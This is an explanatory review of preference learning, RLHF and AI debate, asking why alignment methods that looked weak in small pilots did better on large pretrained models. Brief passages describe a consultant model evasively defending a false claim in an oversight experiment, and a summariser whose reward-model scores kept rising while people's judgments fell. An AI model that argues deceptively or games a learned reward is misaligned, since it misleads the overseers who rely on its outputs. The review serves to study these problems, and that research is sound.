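# Alignment methods that looked weak in small experiments and worked better with large pretrained models

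## How a small experiment can undersell a method

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Most alignment methods either train a system or check its work, and most start in a pilot, which is a small, cheap experiment with a small model, a simple task or few participants. Researchers run pilots because full-sized trials cost too much to run on an untested idea. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

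Some alignment methods looked costly or useless in pilots but later did much better on large pretrained models. The two leading cases are learning from human preferences and debate between AI systems. If the pattern is general, some failed pilots are false negatives, and researchers are dropping methods that would work at larger scale.

### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. The smallest models that Lourie and colleagues trained have 4 million parameters and take under an hour to train on a single graphics chip. Some of the largest public models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

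The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train such models. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, over weeks or months and on tens of thousands of chips or more. A pretrained model has been through this stage before anyone applies the method under study. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a narrower task or kind of behaviour, and it usually takes far less computation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model took 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain the model underneath.

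Lambert also shows what fine-tuning changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model of the same size, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. Both models contain the fact but use it differently. A network without pretraining starts from random weights, with no such stock of facts, and has to learn everything about the task during the experiment.

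### Learning from preferences

Preference learning trains a system from judgments about which of two outputs is better. This helps when quality is easier to judge than to put into a formula, as with scrambled eggs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used preference learning to train networks with no language pretraining to control simulated robots and play Atari games.

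People first compare outputs. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. With a language model, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

The researchers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score, so that its scores agree with the judgments people made. The link between scores and judgments is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

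P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference matters. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The larger penalty makes training shift the weights more strongly, to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%.

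In the last step, the system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference learning with this step added is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It needs relatively little human feedback because the reward model can score millions of outputs that no person will ever look at. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. But the scores only approximate what people want, so optimising for them can produce behaviour people don't want. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons during training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, a system playing the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

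A method's label efficiency is how good a result it reaches for a given number of human judgments. Human judgments are slow and cost money, so poor label efficiency in a pilot can lead researchers to abandon a method even when the final behaviour is good.

### Debate and consultancy

Preference learning depends on people being able to tell which output is better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where people cannot. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a less informed or less able judge decides between them. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for flaws.

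*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes part of a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters are copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and can read an anatomy article that the judge cannot see. The debater assigned "yes" cites a passage in which the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join to form the common bile duct, and concludes that the cystic duct is part of it and therefore the same. The other debater cites the same passage and draws the obvious conclusion that two ducts that merge into a third are separate structures. A program checks each quotation against the article, and it marked the first debater's shortened version as unverified because the wording did not match exactly. In a full debate under these rules, the two sides attack each other's arguments over two more rounds,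 and the judge then picks an answer.

Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, has no opponent. One adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. In the bile duct example, an adviser told to argue "yes" could open with the same passage and bad inference. The judge might ask how a duct can be identical to something it only helps to form, but would have to think of that question alone. Judges sometimes do think of such questions. In another of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, a consultant insists that a computer first beat a professional at the board game Go in 1996. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player, gets evasive answers, and rules against the consultant.

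Experimenters run each consultancy question twice, once with the adviser arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who believed every adviser would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues concede that this makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat. A more demanding test is whether judges do better with debate than with no help.

Debater strength also has a standard measure. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both sides of each question so that no debater benefits from being assigned the easier side. It then converts win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different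 units, with a difference of 1 in reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Both measures can be calculated without knowing the right answer, so a debater can score well while arguing for a wrong one.

### Performance, cost and benefit

A small experiment can understate a method's performance, overstate its drawbacks, or show no benefit where a larger model would show one. People often describe all three as "it works better at scale", but each needs different evidence.

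A method can look weak in a small experiment just because its settings were poor. Every training run depends on hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to them. They trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and counted how many came close to the best result for their size. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, and at 134 million 28.1% did. At those rates, a researcher who tries four random settings has about a 28% chance of finding a good one with the small model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The experiments measured how well models predict text and didn't test an alignment method, so the exact odds may not carry over. But the same sensitivity plausibly affects preference learning, which has hyperparameters of its own.

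An alignment method can require expensive human judgments, and it can also damage the model. The judgments look more expensive next to a small model. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons came to about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. Jan Leike, a co-author of that work, roughly guesses in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from, and that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort. If so, alignment work that costs a tenth as much as developing one model would cost as much as developing another that was ten times cheaper.

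The damage to the model is called the alignment tax. Leike uses the term broadly, for any extra burden of alignment, including staff time and delay. The narrower and more common meaning is the general ability a model loses in alignment training, measured as the drop in its score on some test. The tax can also be measured by the extra computing needed to regain the old score, so if a model must produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. Sometimes the score rises instead, which is called an alignment bonus. Small models may have less ability to spare. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI agents searched for training methods against known kinds of bad behaviour, used only target models under seven billion parameters, and cautions that models of that size may be able to absorb only so much safe behaviour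 before their capability suffers.

A missed benefit is the most troublesome of the three, because careful work at small scale may never reveal it. Some methods need an ability that the small model lacks. Kenton and colleagues found that their weakest judge model gained nothing from debate, which they explain by its inability to follow the argument. The benefit of an ordinary engineering choice can also be harder to see in small models. When Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range, the advantage of one placement grew with model size.

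Suppose a small model scores 40 on a test of good behaviour without a method and 42 with it, and a large model scores 70 without it and 72 with it. A later study of the large model will report 72 where the pilot reported 42, but the method added two points both times. To show that a pilot missed a benefit, an experimenter needs scores with and without the method at each size, and the gap must widen as the model grows. To show that a pilot overstated the number of labels needed or the loss of general ability, the experimenter needs results with several quantities of labels, or general test scores before and after the alignment training, again at more than one size. It is easiest to check whether the pilot understated how well the method works on the small model, since a more thorough search over settings on that model may be enough to show it.

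### Small in what way?

An experiment can be small in its task as well as its model. The 2017 robot and game experiments used toy tasks and small networks without pretraining, and a toy task can make a method look worse or better than it is. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were too confusing for people to judge, which would have made the method look worse. The robot tasks may have made it look better, because their true reward was a simple function of distances, positions and speeds, which is much easier to recover from comparisons than what makes a summary faithful. When researchers later moved preference learning to language, they changed the task, the size of the network, its pretraining, the people giving the judgments and what those people were judging, all at the same time.

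Some early debate pilots were small in another way. They used no AI debaters, only people arguing over a reading passage for one or two turns. When these debates failed to help the judge, the cause may have been the debaters' skill or the short format. A larger model would not fix such an experiment, and its failure is not evidence about small models. Anyone comparing an early disappointing result with a later success has to establish which of these things changed before crediting the size of the model.

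Scale also doesn't always help. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of language-model tasks improved reliably with scale, while others stayed flat and then jumped, got worse, or got worse and then recovered. A few well-known methods that failed in pilots and worked at scale are therefore weak evidence that other failed methods would too, particularly since a method that would fail at both sizes is seldom tested again after its pilot. The question is whether pilots make good methods look bad often and predictably enough to change how researchers should interpret a failed pilot.

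## Preference learning before and after pretrained language models

Between 2017 and 2022, five studies applied preference learning to systems ranging from simulated robots to a commercial language model. Paul Christiano co-wrote four of them. All five collected comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then used reinforcement learning, so their results can be compared. The early systems needed thousands of judgments to learn one Atari game, and sometimes didn't learn it. By 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Pretraining is the obvious explanation for the improvement, but much else changed between the studies.

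### Robots and Atari games

On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues' system needed only 700 human comparisons of clips per task to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which receives the true reward at every step. The researchers also replaced people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the system slightly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. On most tasks, a person's answer was 50% to 100% as useful as one from the program. On a task with a four-legged robot, people's answers were more useful than the program's, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

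The system did less well on the seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 answers from the program, it matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, but on Qbert the system that learned from people never beat the first level. In the racing game Enduro, random driving rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the system that learned from them did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. All the human results come from single runs, so luck may account for some of them.

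The same system also succeeded at a task for which nobody had a reward formula. It taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed the limits of preference learning more clearly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used up to 6,800 comparisons on each of nine games. Without recordings of an expert player to learn from, their system made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where points are rare. Random play in such games produces almost no behavior worth preferring, so many comparisons end in a tie and extra labels add little. Adding recordings solved much of this problem and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

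The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm from the 2017 study. With simulated labels and no recordings, their system scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on BeamRider, compared with 0 and 10,000 for the 2017 system. Doubling the number of labels from 3,400 to 6,800 changed the scores much less, raising Enduro by 200 and lowering BeamRider by 1,000. Much of the apparent weakness of preference learning therefore came from how the system explored the game or used the reward it had learned.

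Labels from people also worked less well than the program's simulated labels. They gave better results only on BeamRider, and clearly worse results on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers. They also tried to teach habits that the game doesn't score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the system learned to play passively.

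Ibarz and colleagues also tried building the reward model partly from pretrained layers, taken from a network that had learned to classify small photographs. This reward model needed slightly fewer labels on a few games, but the gain was so small that they listed the idea among their unsuccessful ones. Photographs have little in common with Atari screens, so the result is weak evidence against pretraining in general. It suggests that what a model learns in pretraining has to be relevant to the task.

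### The first attempt with a language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was the first of the five studies to use a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers asked people to pick the best of four outputs. They started with GPT-2 for both the reward model and the system it trained.

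They also added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x, reinforcement learning maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to the output, π(y|x) is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On one summarising task β was 0.03. An output that training had made a thousand times more likely then lost 0.03 × 6.9, or about 0.2 points, on a scale where the original model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty keeps the text fluent and on topic, which the reward model then doesn't have to teach. It would make no sense for a network that starts from random weights, because there is no original behaviour worth staying close to.

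The method worked on style with very few human judgments. After 5,000 judgments, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text, and 86% when it was vivid description. Models trained with 20,000 judgments were hardly better, winning 52% and 53% of comparisons against the 5,000-judgment models. In 2017, training a system to play an Atari game had also taken about 5,000 judgments, and the system sometimes still failed. But happiness is easy to recognise, and earlier work had shown that pretrained models could learn to classify sentiment from a handful of examples.

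After training on 60,000 judgments from labellers, the summarization model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It was selective about what it copied. Its summaries opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but almost never when the post began with "hi" or a similar greeting. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied by a program with no learning, to the model's summaries.

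A model can easily produce accurate summaries by copying from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check whether text was copied much faster than whether it is true.

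Labellers and researchers also disagreed about which summaries were good. When two researchers judged the same four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller did so 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. (The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labellers, but an appendix gives that figure for agreement between labellers, so the main text seems to have used the wrong row.) Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality of the data had held them back, and did not blame the size of the model.

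### The same task a year later

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with 64,832 comparisons and models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the 1.3-billion model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion model did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer, which accounted for about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size, but after correcting for length, people still preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

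The number of judgments had barely changed since 2019. The 2020 study arguably got less information from them, since picking the best of four outputs ranks it above three others, while each 2020 judgment compared only two. Yet on the same task, the models went from copying to writing summaries that people preferred to human ones. This is weaker evidence for larger pretrained models than it appears, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model already beat the human summaries and was only 1.7 times as large as the 2019 model.

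Stiennon and colleagues had also overhauled the labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2019 because the rate of chance agreement was different. With two options, it was 50%. In 2019, labellers agreed with researchers 13 percentage points more often than chance, and researchers agreed with one another 36 points more often than chance. In 2020, the corresponding figures were 27 and 23 points.

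The program that copies opening sentences doesn't use a language model, so it helps to separate the effect of the labellers from that of the models. In 2019, labellers preferred its three sentences to the human-written Reddit summary 97% of the time. In 2020, labellers rated simple copying poorly on posts from the same Reddit collection. A larger language model can't explain that drop, but the human summaries may have improved a little, since Stiennon and colleagues filtered out very short ones, which were usually poor.

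Stiennon and colleagues also changed the starting point for training by fine-tuning each model to imitate human-written summaries before applying preference learning. Ziegler and colleagues had tried this in 2019 with their 774-million-parameter model, and whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. But only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries from that version were accurate, because the model often swapped names or merged unrelated facts when it paraphrased. Labellers preferred the version that copied more 80% of the time.

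Size may have helped most here. A larger pretrained model is probably better at rewording a post without changing what happened in it, and the new labellers could tell when it succeeded. But the 2020 study also collected its labels in large batches, whereas the 2019 study had collected them continuously during training, and it used a separate network to predict future reward so that this training wouldn't damage the language model. Measuring how much size contributed would have required training the 774-million-parameter model on the 2020 labels with the 2020 method, but Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers only at the two larger sizes.

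### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked for, including stories, brainstorming and questions about code. The resulting model was InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped produce roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers, then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model's training data contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

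Those pairs overlap heavily, so the total number of pairs overstates how much the researchers learned from them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and trained on each one separately, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers who had contributed no training data ranked the models similarly, so InstructGPT had not just learned the preferences of the labellers who supplied its training data.

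The comparison between the 1.3-billion and 175-billion-parameter models is a poor measure of what preference learning adds. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and training on example answers alone produced a large improvement before any rankings were used. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, so its training relied on a model much larger than itself. Ouyang and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their models, partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

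Stiennon and colleagues' result, 61% against 43%, is a fairer test because the larger model had also trained on the task. But the imitation-trained model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the preference-trained model also benefited from thousands of hours of careful paid work. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries. Spending the same money on better summaries to imitate might have narrowed the difference.

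### How many labels is a larger model worth?

In one experiment in the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues kept the task and labellers the same while training seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. They measured how often each model correctly predicted which of two summaries a person had chosen. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the model size added about 1.8.

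These two slopes give an exchange rate between size and labels. Going from 160 million to 6.7 billion parameters multiplies the size by about 42, which is 5.4 doublings:

- gain from size: 5.4 × 1.8 ≈ 9.7 points
- doublings of labels needed for the same gain: 9.7 / 1.1 ≈ 8.8
- increase in labels: 2^8.8 ≈ 450 times

If both trends continued, the small model would need about 3.6 million comparisons to match what the larger model achieved with 8,000.

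The figure of 450 is only a rough estimate. The experiment varied the number of labels eightfold, or three doublings, while the calculation extends the trend to almost nine. The slopes appear in an exponent, so small errors in them change the result a lot. Rounding alone allows anything from about 290 to 720, and if the true slopes were 1.3 points for labels and 1.6 for size, the answer would be about 100. The trends also can't continue forever, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, and people disagree with one another too often for any model to predict them perfectly.

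Within the range tested, using eight times as many labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 3.3 points, and so did using a model about 3.6 times larger. For a team that pays for each comparison, using a larger model instead of collecting more labels is a good trade. But all seven models were pretrained, so the experiment can't show how many labels pretraining itself saves. A more accurate reward model also doesn't always train a better system. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an earlier version of their reward model, its scores for the summaries kept rising while people's opinion of them fell.

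### Did the method become cheaper?

Christiano and colleagues presented their 2017 method as economical from the start, so it doesn't fit very well with the story of a costly method that pretraining made cheap. They saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, because labour was already about as cheap as computing. A year later, however, Ibarz and colleagues called preferences an inefficient way to get information from people, at a few hundred bits per hour.

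In absolute terms, the labels became more numerous and more expensive:

| Study | Model | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Small networks, no pretraining | 700 per robot task; 5,500 per game |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Small networks, no language pretraining | Up to 6,800 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | 5,000 for a style; 60,000 for summaries |
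| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 for summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

In 2017, one person could provide the labels for a game in about five hours, and training took about a day on one GPU. In 2020, the comparisons took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took about 320 GPU-days. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took an average of nearly two minutes or longer, against a few seconds for a pair of game clips. Some of the extra time was needed because a labeller has to read a post before judging its summary, and some went into the careful labelling that made the 2020 results possible.

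Preference learning did become a smaller part of the total effort. The main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3 had. The labels also had much broader effects. In 2017, five hours of judgments trained a system to play one game, and nothing it learned was useful for the next. The InstructGPT labels were almost entirely in English and contained little code, yet the model could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about a program. This is an improvement in label efficiency, but it is hard to quantify because no 2017 system attempted anything comparable.

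### More labels, or better ones?

Later work by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied the size of the models, the amount of data and the algorithm. Gains from more data and computing soon became small, and RLHF improved less with scale than pretraining did. Larger models also gained less from RLHF than smaller ones. If that holds generally, the benefit of preference learning doesn't keep growing with model size, even though it rose a lot from small networks to pretrained ones.

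A plateau can also mean that a model needs few labels. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model that compares answers using written criteria improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed flat up to 20,000. The model that wrote the criteria scored 85.6 on average after 1,000 examples and 86.0 after 12,000. The shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish a method that learns fast from one that gets stuck, because the difference is in how good the result is where the curve flattens.

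Data quality matters at least as much as quantity, as it did in 2019 and 2020. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered nearly all the popular public preference datasets and trained a reward model on each one, and another on all of them combined. None did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated selection. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts in the training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model noticeably worse.

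Larger reward models still seem to help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned from reward models, or judges, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In a fit across 16 combinations of sizes, doubling the size of a judge that gave only a verdict raised the trained model's rating by about 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons against a model trained with the smaller judge. Among judges that reasoned before answering, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

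The largest recent claim about label efficiency comes from a better algorithm, with no change in model size. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons. It did as well as the same model trained the ordinary way on 200,000 comparisons, all collected before training. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 comparisons. To choose each comparison, the language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair would win. The system then requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. For example, comparing two answers that both call a comment positive would provide almost no information, so the method favors comparing "positive" with "neutral".

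A reward model made every comparison in place of people. It was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgments. The same reward model then scored the results, so the experiment couldn't show whether the trained model had learned to get high scores from the simulator in ways that people would dislike. The simulator also chose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models in the experiment assumed. Human labellers fit that formula less well, as Ibarz and colleagues found. The tenfold saving may well hold with human labellers, but this hasn't been tested yet.

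Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in the data needed, from a billion comparisons to one million. They extrapolated this from 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so a billion comparisons is 5,000 times their data. They fitted the win rate after n comparisons with the curve w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where a and b are constants estimated from the results. When b is above zero, the curve always approaches a 100% win rate, so extrapolating from it means assuming that neither method will plateau below that. Hou and colleagues, however, found that gains from extra data ran out quickly.

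Simulated labels let researchers study much wider ranges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold range compared with Stiennon and colleagues' eightfold range. Collecting that many careful human judgments for one experiment would be very expensive. But an experiment with simulated labels can't capture the human confusion and haste that did so much damage in 2019.

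In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried a simple version of asking for feedback on the pairs that a reward model is least sure of. They used three reward models and found that the method made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing pairs at random and dropped it. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues credited a version of the same idea with a large part of their savings on a 9-billion-parameter pretrained model. The technique looked useless in early experiments and later seemed to help, but the later version uses a hundred small networks instead of three and has so far worked only with simulated feedback. It is unknown whether the original version would have worked on a larger model.

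## The same method tried at several model sizes

The 2019 and 2020 summarisation studies differed in labelling and training as well as model size, which obscured the effect of size. A size sweep avoids most of this problem. Researchers apply one method to several models that differ in size but share a design and pretraining data, then score them all on the same tests. If the method hurts the small models and helps the large ones, better labelling or an easier task can't explain the difference.

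Factors other than size can still explain a difference in results. Researchers often use the same training settings for every size, and a small model may do badly because the settings suit a large one. The training data may come mostly from the largest model in the sweep. The models usually belong to one family, so the size at which a result changes may differ in other families. As with the seven reward models of 2020, every model in the sweeps below is pretrained, so the sweeps can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

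### A long prompt and a few hundred labels

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) tested seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model was roughly four times as large as the one before, and all seven trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments).

Their simplest method involved no further training. Before each request, they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an AI assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so the conversations steer it towards behaving like that assistant.

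On two tests of writing short Python programs, the smaller models did significantly worse with this prompt, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues think the long prompt confuses small models. But on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear trend by size. Reformatting the Lambada questions changed scores far more than the prompt did, so small differences on this test are weak evidence that the prompt helps or hurts.

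Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but with it, toxicity fell as models grew. When the models continued text that was already toxic, the large reductions appeared only at about 12 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues warn that methods like this may be harder to evaluate on small models. Testing only a small model would have overstated the damage to coding and missed most of the reduction in toxicity.

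People's ratings of the prompted models rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers don't believe the two largest models were equally good. They attribute the similar ratings to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Ratings that level off as models grow can therefore reflect the limits of the judges. Hurried labelling had distorted the 2019 summarisation results in a similar way.

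In the same study, Askell and colleagues tried to get more out of a small number of human judgments by adding a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pretraining and training on those judgments. In this stage, the reward model learns from millions of pairs that people have already ranked for other reasons, such as Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 or 5,000 pairs from each of seven other datasets, which covered summaries, common sense and five kinds of moral judgment.

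With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models above about a billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. A pilot with a 200-million-parameter model and 500 pairs would have missed this gain in label efficiency and suggested that the extra stage was useless. The size threshold may be less firm than it looks, because a figure caption in the same paper reports similar gains for smaller models but does not give the number of pairs they needed.

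The form of the extra data also mattered. The researchers could train the model either to rank answer A above answer B or to label A "good" and B "bad". Labels gave about 5 percentage points more accuracy than rankings after 500 pairs, and 2 points more after 5,000, probably because a model that has learned a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. A pilot that used rankings would have made the technique look less effective than it was, even on a large model.

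Askell and colleagues also compared preference learning with imitation, in which a model trains only on the better output of each pair. On three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as judging summaries, preference learning did much better, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, the two methods did about equally well at all sizes, so a pilot experiment on program correctness would not have shown the advantage even with a large model.

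### RLHF as a tax and as a bonus

A few months later, many of the same researchers applied RLHF to models in the same range of sizes and reported the results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers then used seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language to compare the models' general ability before and after training.

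When questions came without worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average score, an effect known as an alignment tax, but raised the average scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. The researchers add in a footnote that alignment work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

Crowdworkers judged that RLHF improved the behaviour of even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest one. A pilot on a small model would have shown this improvement, but it would also have wrongly suggested that RLHF must make a model less capable.

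The bonus was modest, and RLHF barely changed the large models' scores when the questions came with worked examples. Part of the bonus may therefore come from RLHF helping models understand what kind of answer is wanted, which worked examples also do. On a programming test, RLHF lowered small models' scores and raised larger models' scores, but adding a couple of code examples to the prompt improved the largest model without RLHF slightly more.

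The experiment's setup may also explain part of the small models' alignment tax. Nearly all the human comparisons used replies from 52-billion-parameter models. A reward model trained on those comparisons was trained on little text like a small model's, so its scores for that text are less reliable. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found small models harder to train stably, stopped some runs early, and left a 3-billion-parameter model out of the programming test because of this instability. Collecting comparisons of small models' own replies, or choosing training settings more carefully, might have reduced the tax.

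The researchers listed the possible answers in each multiple-choice question, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. They warn that this makes ability seem to appear more suddenly as models get larger than it does.

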